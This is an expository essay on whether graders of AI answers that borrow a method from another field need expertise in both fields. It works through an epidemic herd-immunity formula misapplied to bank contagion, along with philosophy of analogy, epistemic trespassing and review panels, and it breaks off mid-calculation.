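# Who can grade AI answers that combine two technical fields

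## What a grader must check when an answer borrows from another field

Large language models often answer hard questions by taking a method from one field and applying it in another. A model may explain bank failures with the mathematics of epidemics, or traffic jams with the physics of fluids. Some of these answers are correct, but others sound right and are wrong because the method depends on an assumption that is true in its original field and false in the new one. Graders have to tell the two apart, and researchers disagree about what a grader needs to know to do this.

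A rater, or grader, is a person who scores a model's output. Raters may mark an answer correct or incorrect, usually against a reference answer that an expert wrote in advance. They may compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Or they may follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, and award points for each one the answer meets. Developers now give much of this work to AI judges, which are language models that grade model outputs.

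Developers and customers compare models by benchmark scores, which average grades over many questions. Experts also decide what goes into a benchmark's answer key by judging proposed answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly, so the model learns to make mistakes that raters regularly approve.

Domain transfer means using knowledge from one field, the source domain, to explain or solve something in another, the target domain. Transfer conditions are what must be true in the target domain for that knowledge to apply there. For example, a biologist can use the formula for compound interest to predict the growth of a bacterial colony if the bacteria do not run short of food. A rater with dual-domain expertise knows enough about both fields to say what the transfer conditions are and whether they hold. A single-field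 expert knows only one of the two fields.

Two numbers describe how well a rater does. The true approval rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts, and the false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. Both are needed, because a rater who approves everything has a perfect true approval rate and the worst possible false approval rate. Agreement between raters does not show that they are right, since two people who overlook the same transfer condition will agree.

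### How an analogy carries a mechanism across

The best-known account of this kind of borrowing is Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), from the psychology of analogy. It distinguishes an object's attributes from its relations to other objects. For example, being yellow is an attribute of the sun, while revolving around the sun is a relation between a planet and the sun. Higher-order relations connect relations to one another, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. For Gentner, an analogy is the claim that a structure of relations from one domain also holds in another, whatever the objects are like.

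Gentner's main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system. A reader matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, ignores attributes such as the sun's yellow color, and carries over some of the relations between the objects. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explained this by the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. The equations of a central force connect mass with force, distance and motion, so that a change in one changes the others, but they don't include temperature.

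A grader should check whether an answer that borrows from another field rests on shared causal relations or only on surface similarity, but an answer can pass this check and still be wrong. Surface similarity, such as a sunflower looking like the sun, is what Gentner called a mere appearance match, which she said has very little explanatory power. In a footnote, she also separated the rules people use to interpret an analogy from the question of whether to accept it. People can work out what an implausible analogy means, just as they can parse an implausible sentence, but whether the analogy's conclusions are plausible is "a separate matter".

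Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists three requirements for the inferences drawn from an analogy. They must fit the structure of the comparison, they must not contradict what is known about the target, and they should be relevant to the person's goal, if there is one. The second is the hardest for a grader to check because it requires knowledge of the target domain, and even a close reading of the answer can't supply facts that the answer leaves out.

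Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, built the same separation into a formal definition. They wanted to find scientific papers whose ideas could solve a problem in another field. They represented each research problem as a set of objects and the relations among them, and counted two problems as analogous if at least two objects in one had counterparts in the other and at least one relation between those objects also held between their counterparts. This test is easy to pass, and a correspondence between two problems does not guarantee that the solution to one will work for the other, so they also required that the borrowed idea help to solve the new problem.

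### Thinking of an analogy and judging it

The similarities that bring an analogy to mind differ from those that make it a sound one. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, asked 30 students to read 18 short stories mixed with 14 filler stories. About a week later, the students read 18 new stories, each matching one of the original 18 in a particular way, and wrote down any old story they remembered. In one original, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The analogous version replaced the hawk with a small country that survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its computers to the attacker and receives a promise of peace. The surface version kept a bird and a hunter but changed what causes what. In that version, an eagle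 gives away her feathers first, and the hunter later kills her with a bolt fitted with them.

Surface matches reminded students of the original story 78% of the time, and analogies 44%. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how well conclusions drawn from one story would hold for the other. Here analogies scored higher, averaging 4.40 against 2.80 for surface matches. Stories that shared only individual events with the original, and neither its characters nor its causes, averaged 2.74, so surface resemblance added almost nothing to judged soundness. The instructions had warned students against superficial resemblances, which may have pushed these ratings in the expected direction. Gentner and colleagues removed the warning in their second experiment, and across their studies soundness ratings still followed shared relations, while recall mainly followed surface similarity.

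Other psychologists objected that memorising an experimenter's stories is an artificial task. The objection had some support, since people produce many more analogies when trying to persuade someone. A later study, which Gentner describes, used popular films that participants had already seen. When a new situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when the resemblance was only relational.

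These results suggest that people can judge an analogy well once it is in front of them, but the conditions were favorable. The two stories contained everything that bore on the analogy's soundness, so participants needed no outside knowledge. A rater reading a technical answer, by contrast, sees only the relations the answer mentions.

People also benefit a great deal when someone else supplies the analogy. Gentner and colleagues recount an experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without destroying the flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided, around 30% found it after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, and about 75% found it once they had a hint that the story might be relevant. Most people could use the analogy, but needed the hint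 to think of it.

A language model largely removes that obstacle. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, note that a model retrieves its analogies from its training data, sometimes with a searchable database added. That data covers the literature of nearly every technical field, which is more than any person knows. Models also learn to produce likely text, and passages that link two fields follow a familiar form, in which the writer names a mechanism, pairs up the parts and draws the conclusion. The fields often share vocabulary already, as with the word "contagion" in finance. The form doesn't require the writer to list the transfer conditions, and specialists writing for one another tend to omit them because their readers know them. This is an inference from how models learn, and nobody has measured it directly, but it would explain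 why a model can write a fluent link between almost any two fields whether or not the link holds.

Language models have only recently become able to connect distant fields. *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) found that early models such as BERT and GPT-2 did badly at completing analogies between distant domains. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a research problem, one useful paper from another topic and 150 decoys. The model ranked the useful paper in its top ten 81% of the time, compared with 26% for the best of eleven existing search tools. Language models had also been used to label which papers were useful, so part of the gap may reflect similarities between models, although a human annotator's labels closely matched theirs.

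Many links between distant fields are valuable. In 1986, Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining evidence from literatures that had never referred to each other (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). So a grader cannot treat distance between the fields as a sign of error, and can only tell whether a link is sound by checking whether the conditions for the borrowed idea hold in the new field.

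### An epidemic formula applied to banks

Suppose someone asks a model how many banks a government must strengthen to prevent a banking crisis. The model answers that an epidemic stops once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of people are immune. It then says that bank failures spread with an R0 of 3, so strengthening 67% of banks will stop a crisis.

The formula is right. *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling* defines R0, the basic reproduction number, as the number of new infections that one infected individual causes before immunity builds up. If a share v of the population is immune, that share of the would-be infections doesn't happen, and each case leads to R0 × (1 − v) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which means v is greater than 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 3, the threshold is two thirds, and *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic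 Target* gives the same 67%.

The formula also holds only under certain conditions. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* links the "classic" threshold to models with homogeneous mixing, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A more basic condition follows from the definition of R0, which counts only infections that one individual passes to another. If people can also catch the disease from a shared well, an R0 estimated from personal contacts will be too low, and so will the threshold.

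Serious research on banking has used the comparison with disease. Haldane and May's 2011 *Nature* article, *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, drew on food webs and networks of infection to study the stability of banking. The economist Thomas Lux, quoted in Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, agreed that research on banking crises should use what other sciences know about networks. The parallel is partly mathematical. If each failed bank brings down more than one other on average, failures can keep spreading. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, identifies that average with the basic reproduction number.

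Loans between banks fit the comparison with infection well. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. If a lender's loss is larger than its equity, the owners' capital that absorbs losses, the lender fails too. The loss passes through a contract between two particular banks, much as an infection passes between two people.

Banks can also harm each other with no contract between them, as *The Physics of Financial Networks* (2021) states. When a bank in trouble sells its bonds in a hurry, their price falls, and every other bank that holds them takes a loss. Some of those banks may then fail and sell their bonds too. In *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012) modelled banks that do not lend to one another and still found cascades of failures. Some of their simulations begin with a fall in the price of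 one asset rather than a bank failure.

So the condition fails at an important point. Caccioli concludes from the empirical work on banks that shared assets have a larger effect than interbank lending, and *Systemic Risk* (2019) agrees. When Caccioli and colleagues wrote in 2012, many people already believed that shared assets had been the main route of contagion in the 2007–2009 crisis.

Invented numbers can illustrate the error. Suppose the R0 of 3 counts only failures through loans. With 67% of banks strengthened, each failure leads to 3 × 0.33 = 0.99 more, and the crisis barely dies out. Now suppose each failure would also bring down 1.5 banks through falling prices if none were strengthened. Each failure then leads to 4.5 × 0.33, or about 1.5 more, and the crisis grows. If the two channels simply add up, 78% of banks would have to be strengthened to stop it, but the combined effect may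 be worse. Caccioli describes a study of the Austrian banking network in which neither channel alone would necessarily cause a large cascade, but the two together could make the whole system unstable if banks' assets were similar enough.

R0 could arguably include every channel, since Caccioli derives a reproduction number for the price channel as well. Even then, the formula might not hold, because a strengthened bank is a poor counterpart to an immune person, who neither catches the disease nor passes it on. A bank can survive a loss and still sell assets to bring its debts back into line with its capital, and those sales push prices down for everyone else. In one model that Caccioli reviews, such precautionary selling made the system less stable than if banks had done nothing.

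Price falls also accumulate. Caccioli and colleagues describe a bank that can withstand the failure of one other bank but not of two. Their calculation follows failures one at a time and leaves out such cases, so a system can look stable by its reproduction number and still collapse.

Homogeneous mixing also fails, because real lending networks have a few highly connected banks and many with few connections. It therefore matters a great deal which 67% the government strengthens. An expert might also question the figure of 3. Studies that fit lending networks to real data have typically found little contagion through loans alone, according to Caccioli, so a grader who accepts 3 for that channel is accepting an assumption.

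| Step | Field that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An epidemic stops once a share 1 − 1/R0 is immune | Epidemiology | True, given homogeneous mixing and spread by contact |
| An R0 of 3 gives 67% | Arithmetic | True |
| Each bank failure leads to three more through loans | Banking | Assumed true |
| Harm passes between banks only by contact | Both | False |
| A strengthened bank passes on no harm | Both | False if the bank sells assets to survive |

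The model's answer omits the last two steps, although its conclusion depends on them. An epidemiologist knows that the threshold requires spread by contact but may not know that banks bring each other down through bond prices. A banking expert knows about bond prices but may not realize that the formula can't account for them. Each can check the familiar half, find it correct and approve the whole answer. The answer is persuasive because, as Gentner's work would predict, people judge an analogy sound when it carries over a connected causal system. The flaw is that banks affect each other through bond prices, a relation in the target domain that has no counterpart in the source.

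The banking case is also easier than many, because people who know both subjects have already written about financial contagion, and a diligent rater could look the problem up. When a model proposes a pairing of fields for the first time, there may be nothing to look up. The physicist Neil Johnson was wary even of the banking case in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, a reply to Haldane and May. He observed that everyone can see where the comparison of electricity with water breaks down, because nobody unplugs a television to get a glass of water. He thought even many experts lack that kind of intuition about finance.

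There are four main views on who can grade an answer like this one. The most demanding is that the grader must know both fields, because only such a person will connect the condition with the fact that violates it. Another is that an epidemiologist and a banking expert can grade it together by pooling what they know. A third is that non-experts can reach the right verdict with help, for example from AI systems that criticise the answer or debate it. The fourth is that tests should replace judgement wherever possible, for example by trying the policy on a simulated banking system and counting the failures instead of asking anyone whether 67% is enough.

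## The view that the grader must know both fields

On this view, an epidemiologist who approves the answer about banks has judged badly even if the answer is right, because they cannot tell whether it is. Ballantyne (2019) makes the philosophical case in *Epistemic Trespassing*. An epistemic trespasser is someone who is competent to judge in one field and passes judgement in another where they are not. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers ran studies and found no such effect.

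### Questions that belong to two fields

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, and treats expertise as relative to a field at a particular time. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

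Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it requires evidence from two or more fields, skills from two or more fields, or both. One such question, studied by palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, is what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. A question can be hybridized even if only experts from one field discuss it.

A model can bring a second field into a question that began in one. If a user asks how many banks a government must strengthen, a developer who assigns raters by topic will send the answer to a banking expert. But if the model answered with an epidemic formula, judging the answer also takes knowledge of epidemiology, so a rater who knows only banking isn't suited to grade it.

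Ballantyne's argument against the lone expert is about how the expert reached the verdict, and it doesn't bear directly on whether the verdict is right. People who answer a hybridized question from one field can see that they judged without relevant evidence or skills from elsewhere, which gives them a reason to be less confident. Ballantyne contrasts them with a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault and runs only the quick one. The mechanic can ignore the slow test because the quick one is good enough, but experts who know that a question is hybridized have reason to doubt that their own field is good enough.

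Trespassers can defend themselves in three ways, and Ballantyne thinks each rarely works. They can say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but they usually need to know that field to tell. They can say that their own evidence settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why the debate continues. Or they can say that their skills carry over, which Ballantyne answers with studies from psychology. In a 1991 study, Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War. The historians did better than the students, but specialists in American history did better than other historians. In another study, experimenters told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One student who answered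 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

Psychologists call the second mistake overzealous transfer, and a model also makes it when it applies a formula when the formula's conditions aren't met. A rater needs more than skill to catch this mistake, because even an expert whose skills carried over perfectly to the other field would lack that field's evidence. A rater's confidence is little help either. Ballantyne cites Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that people who lack knowledge of a subject often can't tell that they do.

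None of these studies measured graders, and some of them tested children. Ballantyne's conclusion is about how confident a trespasser may reasonably be, not how often trespassers get things wrong. Still, the pattern is easy to find outside the laboratory. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* observes that an expert on how viruses evolve typically can't judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critical account of Canadian guidelines on breast screening, complains that kidney specialists chaired the guideline panel in 2011 and 2018, and that the panel included no breast surgeon, radiologist, pathologist or oncologist. The panel's makeup doesn't by itself show that it reached the wrong conclusion.

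### Tests for a borrowed mechanism

Philosophers of science have tried to say what a person with the right knowledge should check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out three requirements that Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 for analogical arguments in science. The two domains must share observable similarities. The relations within the source domain must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target. The argument fails if the target is known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source.

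The theory of heat illustrates the last requirement. Eighteenth-century scientists saw that heat moves from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and inferred that heat is also a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so in Hesse's view this finding made the analogy unacceptable.

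All three requirements have proved too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy without any observable similarities, and physicists often start from shared equations. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points, so his argument would have failed the causal condition. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

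Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with that last problem by starting from the conclusion. Its first condition, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source domain between the features the two domains share and the further feature that the argument carries over. Its second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference between the domains that would prevent it.

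Bartha's example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The way to judge this suggestion is to look at the proof for rectangles, since counting similarities between rectangles and boxes doesn't help. One proof uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The critical question is whether this fact has a counterpart for boxes. It does, because the same is true of three positive numbers. A box has three pairs of matching faces. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of the three face areas, and their product is the square of the volume. So the volume is largest when the faces are equal, which makes the box a cube.

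| Test | Knowledge of the source | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse: observable similarities | What the source is like | What the target is like |
| Hesse: causal condition | Which relations are causal | Any reason to deny that such relations hold there |
| Hesse: no essential difference | Which properties are essential | Whether any of them is missing |
| Bartha: prior association | Why the mechanism works | None |
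| Bartha: potential for generalization | Which features the mechanism depends on | Whether those features are present |

Prior association is the only test that requires knowledge of just one field, and the only one that doesn't involve the target. A source expert who finds the mechanism familiar and correctly stated has therefore confirmed only the prior association.

Judging how well the two structures match doesn't remove the need to know both fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely. A grader has to know something about both microbes and the history of Mars to see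 this.

Philosophers disagree about how much such tests can achieve. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, rejects the search for a general scheme and holds that each analogical inference depends on facts about the particular case. We easily recognise the false analogies in logic textbooks because we already understand the cases. A warning about weak analogies would hardly have helped an early nineteenth-century scientist who thought of heat as a fluid. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal scheme exists but defends his own conditions as guidance. He pictures an advocate presenting an analogy to a polite and moderately sceptical critic.

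Under either position, a grader must rely mostly on knowledge of the two fields. If Bartha is right, the grader can use the tests to decide what to ask, but needs that knowledge to answer the questions. If Norton is right, the grader has little to go on except the facts, and a general rubric for cross-field answers would be even less useful. Norton's example of heat also shows that expertise in both fields may not be enough. Before Joule's work, a scientist could have known everything then known about fluids and heat and still have approved the analogy.

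### When a causal result can travel

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) states mathematically when researchers can apply a causal effect measured by experiment in one population to another population that they can only observe. The effect is transportable if they can calculate it for the new population from the experiment, the observations and their assumptions about how the populations differ.

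Suppose researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. In a causal diagram, each arrow stands for a direct influence. Here, treatment and age each have an arrow to recovery, and age also has an arrow to treatment because older people seek treatment more often. Pearl and Bareinboim add a square, labelled S, for whatever makes the cities different, and draw an arrow from S to age. They draw no arrow from S to recovery, which assumes that the treatment works equally well in both cities at any given age.

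Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and Q for probabilities in New York, with x for treatment, y for recovery and z for age. The expression do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment and people don't choose it for themselves. The formula is then

Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × Q(z),

where the sum runs over all ages. In words, researchers take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. With invented numbers, suppose 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover under treatment. If three quarters of people in Los Angeles are younger, 70% of patients there recover. If only half of New Yorkers are younger, the prediction for New York is 60%.

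Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't affect treatment or recovery, but they correlate with age, which nobody measured. Suppose also that 80% of people with weaker skills recover, compared with 40% of people with stronger skills, and that a quarter of people in Los Angeles have stronger skills, compared with half in New York. The formula again gives 60% for New York. But if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skills younger, the difference in skills has no bearing on recovery, and the right prediction is 70%. If New Yorkers are older, 70% may be wrong.

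The data on treatment, skills and recovery can't be used to tell which of these stories is true, so someone has to know why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this knowledge is "more demanding" than what is needed to draw a causal diagram for either population alone, and they call it a prerequisite for justifying any transfer. If S might influence every variable, we can't conclude anything about one city from an experiment in the other.

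Doctors face this problem whenever they apply a trial's results to their own patients. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* points out that trials often have entry rules so strict that they exclude a substantial portion of the patients who come to the clinic. This violates positivity, one of the conditions listed in the review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* Positivity requires that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the study. To check it, a doctor needs to know both whom the trial admitted and who comes to the clinic.

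These are also the easy cases, because Los Angeles and New York have the same variables and, in the basic theory, the two populations share one causal diagram. When an answer applies ideas about epidemics to banks, someone must first decide what in banking corresponds to infection and immunity. Banking may also contain a causal route that epidemics lack. The theory doesn't specify who must hold the knowledge, but it does show that knowing each side separately may not be enough to answer the question.

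### Why the two kinds of knowledge must meet

These ideas combine into an argument for the demanding view:

1. A borrowed mechanism works in the target only if its transfer conditions hold there.
2. Knowledge of the source field yields the conditions, because it includes why the mechanism works.
3. Knowledge of the target field yields the facts that satisfy or break those conditions.
4. To detect an error, a grader must connect a condition with the fact that breaks it.

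A banking expert already knows the fact that sinks the answer about banks, but it is one of thousands and nothing singles it out.

An epidemiologist could write down the conditions and a banking expert could check them, but this works only for conditions that epidemiologists know they rely on, such as homogeneous mixing. Experts usually don't mention conditions that always hold in their own field. Nobody teaches epidemiology students that immune people don't sell bonds, and an epidemiologist would think to write it down only after learning how banks behave under stress. The list of such conditions is endless, and someone who knows the target field can tell which ones are worth stating.

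Whether the grader must know both fields therefore depends on how often source experts would think to list the condition that fails. If they usually would, one person doesn't need to have all the knowledge, and Ballantyne himself thinks that working with a colleague from the other field can make a trespasser's view more reasonable. Otherwise, a grader who knows both fields has an advantage that is hard to replace.

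The argument is also stronger for accepting an answer than for rejecting one. A single false step invalidates a chain of reasoning, so an epidemiologist who sees that the model has misstated the herd-immunity formula can reject its reasoning without knowing anything about banks. Accepting the reasoning means vouching for every step. If the demanding view is right, single-field experts should do well on answers with an error inside their own field, but have a high false approval rate on answers in which each half is correct and only the link between them fails.

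### How much of the second field is enough

Under Ballantyne's definition, a field can be a very narrow set of questions, so dual-domain expertise doesn't require two full careers, which hardly anyone has. A grader of the answer about banks needs to know how failures spread from bank to bank, but not mortgage law. Ballantyne's model of good conduct is Al Mele, a philosopher of action who heard claims that neuroscientists had shown free will to be an illusion. Mele learned enough of the science to understand what it implied for the debate, much less than he would need to run a neuroscience laboratory.

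Levy and Varley set a stricter standard in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but almost always lack a sense of whom to defer to and how, which comes largely from long experience in a field. A rater who has read three papers on financial contagion may understand each one and still not know that specialists stopped believing one of them years ago.

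How much a grader needs to know probably also depends on whether the answer includes its assumptions. If an answer includes a note that its formula assumes spread by contact, a grader with a modest knowledge of banking can look up whether banks harm each other in other ways. Without that note, the grader has to notice that the assumption is missing, which takes much more familiarity with the subject.

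Some philosophers object that Ballantyne treats fields as too separate. Fields overlap, and some lie inside others. A structural engineer knows enough about soil to question a geologist's report on the ground under a bridge, and the geologist should take the question seriously. In their view, experts may speak about the parts of a neighbouring field in which they are competent, and they routinely do so on hospital wards and building sites.

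The objection is right about neighbouring fields, so more people can grade cross-field answers than job titles would suggest. But a grader still needs to know the relevant parts of both fields. The engineer can judge the answer because knowing the relevant part of geology is dual-domain expertise on that question. The overlap between two fields may also not cover the error. Epidemiologists and researchers who model financial networks share a good deal of mathematics, and the mathematics in the answer about banks was fine. The error came from something that only one of the two groups studies. Errors in connecting two fields will often fall outside the overlap, because experts on both sides can check what they share.

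*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that, in the coronavirus emergency, experts from outside epidemiology may have been obliged to do things that would have been irresponsible on a question such as vaccination. A grader is rarely under such pressure and could decline to give a verdict, although many grading schemes allow only "correct" and "incorrect".

It is also unclear who decides where a field ends. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* discusses Ballantyne's example of Richard Dawkins, a biologist whom philosophers of religion accuse of trespassing. It questions why philosophers should own questions about God when clergy and sociologists also have a claim. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep outsiders out of a debate. It matters less in grading, where a rater only needs to know a particular condition and a particular fact, whichever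 department teaches them. But it is serious in grading too when two disciplines disagree about the fact.

### A shortage of graders

The practical objection is that very few people know both fields. Ballantyne calls Mele's response "far from ordinary" and notes that most scientists and philosophers who work on free will have not done the same. Universities do train people for some well-established pairings. Doctoral students in the philosophy of physics, for example, must take a standard sequence of graduate physics courses. But a hundred fields make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three. A language model can draw on any of these, and nobody knows which combination it will use until it has answered.

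Finding the right people would be hard even where they exist. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often spot a witness testifying outside their expertise by looking at credentials and track record. A developer could screen raters the same way, and would catch an epidemiologist who has never studied banks. But credentials usually certify one field at a time, and nobody has a track record in a new combination. A doctor who later became an economist, for example, may know both fields without ever having connected them. That person is probably the best grader available, but has never had a chance to find out how well the connection works.

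The requirement that a grader know both fields can be correct even if it is impractical to meet. If it is correct, many cross-field answers that now receive a score have had no reliable grader. Ballantyne advises experts who cannot learn the second field to answer only questions within their own, or to answer conditionally. For example, an epidemiologist could say that strengthening 67% of banks is enough if banks harm each other only through contact. That verdict is sound, but it can't serve as a grade until someone else says whether the condition holds.

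## The view that a panel of single-field experts is enough

An epidemiologist who gives such a conditional verdict about the banks has done half of the grading. A banking expert can do the other half by saying that banks also harm each other without any contact. On this view, nobody has to know both fields, as long as one expert knows the condition, another knows whether it holds, and the two talk to each other.

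Panels are appealing mainly because they make graders much easier to find. One expert in each of a hundred fields would cover all 4,950 pairs of fields, so a developer wouldn't need a separate grader for each pair. Hospitals already plan cancer treatment this way, with a surgeon, a radiologist and an oncologist discussing the same patient. The difficulty arises when one expert knows a condition that the answer depends on and another knows a fact that violates it. If neither knows that the other's piece matters, the two may never come up in the same discussion.

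### How panels judge what most members cannot

Funding bodies have faced this problem for decades. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) draws on 81 interviews with members, chairs and officers of 12 panels that awarded fellowships in five American competitions in the humanities and social sciences. Almost every proposal was based in one discipline and borrowed methods, materials or theories from others.

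Panelists formally had equal votes, but each claimed authority over certain topics and the rest deferred. They also judged each proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline, so an anthropologist wouldn't fault a political scientist for writing like a political scientist. One historian wanted to dispute a colleague's low opinion of some proposals, but gave up after hearing that eleven books in Russian already covered the subject. Another, the only historian on their panel, felt almost uncomfortable with how readily everyone accepted a historian's word, and then deferred to the others in the same way.

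Since panelists couldn't check an expert's verdict, they looked for signs that the expert had nothing to gain from it. Experts won trust by judging their own discipline strictly and by disclosing their ties to applicants without being asked. One panelist who suspected a personal bias against anthropology and history calculated average scores, found the bias and told the panel. A panel chair remarked that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through.

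All of this is evidence of honesty, but a panel can learn little from it about whether the expert understands more than one field. An honest banking expert may have no idea what the herd-immunity formula assumes.

Panelists were also more lenient toward proposals from other disciplines, mainly because they couldn't see what was wrong with them. An English professor gave high marks to proposals that sounded exciting, until someone from the field pointed out that the work wasn't original. The panelists could correct those marks in discussion because one of them knew the field. When spotting a fault takes knowledge of two fields, a panel may have no one who can do it. Another English scholar had worried about this in their own work, which applied Foucault's theories to a set of government accounts. Other people could judge the use of Foucault, but nobody else knew the accounts well enough to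 tell whether the scholar had misread them.

Every panelist Lamont and colleagues interviewed believed that the panel had picked the most deserving proposals. But the interviews were about how panelists come to see a decision as fair, and a decision that seems fair can still be wrong. The most frequent cause of conflict was a panelist failing to defer, which may be why someone with a vague doubt about the other field's half of an answer would keep quiet.

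### Learning to speak another field's language

A panelist who questions a colleague from another field has to understand that field well enough to ask something useful. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise, and normally speak the language too. Collins and Evans think people learn the language through long conversation with specialists, and that classroom teaching is no substitute. They also think peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise.

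They test for it with an imitation game, in which judges question a practitioner and a pretender and try to tell them apart. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes how Collins and a gravitational physicist each answered an expert's seven questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven of the researchers were unsure and two chose Collins. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues found more generally that judges couldn't distinguish people well versed in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who didn't know the language well.

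Passing such a test doesn't show that someone can grade. The organisers banned mathematical questions and removed obvious signs of style from the answers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, argues that mathematics is central to the work, which an experimental physicist in the field confirmed. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another specialism than by a sociologist who could pass the test.

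An argument Collins had during the fieldwork comes closer to grading a transfer. In 2000 Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments 4 kilometres long, was confident that the design would work. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large instrument needed to have enough light, and it had not. Collins then asked whether power recycling could add noise. Barish agreed that it could, but called this a technical problem, not a fundamental one.

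Collins had identified an unstated condition for transferring conclusions from the small instrument to the large one, which was that the large one would have no sources of noise that the small one lacked. Collins was building on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and also concluded that the decision should stay with the physicists, who had to take responsibility for it.

Someone with interactional expertise can therefore know enough to ask the right question but too little to settle the answer. For the answer about banks, asking the right question would nearly be enough. An epidemiologist who had talked for years with people who study bank failures would have heard about falling bond prices, and could reject the 67% even if they couldn't calculate the correct figure. But that epidemiologist would have dual-domain expertise on this question, so a panel that relies on such a member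 has partly accepted the demanding view.

Preparing a grader this way is also slow. Collins passed the test after nearly a decade of immersion. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science can make people feel they understand it when they don't, and a fluent answer from a language model could easily have the same effect on a panelist. One check they suggest is whether someone knows which publications specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it, but an outsider who came across it would have had no reason to distrust it.

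### Why the procedure matters more than the number of experts

Suppose that an answer depends on a false transfer condition, and that a single-field expert has a probability of 0.15 of noticing. All the numbers here are invented. Five experts read the answer independently and vote, and the panel rejects it if at least three of them have noticed the problem. The probability of that is

Σ C(5, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(5 − k) ≈ 0.027,

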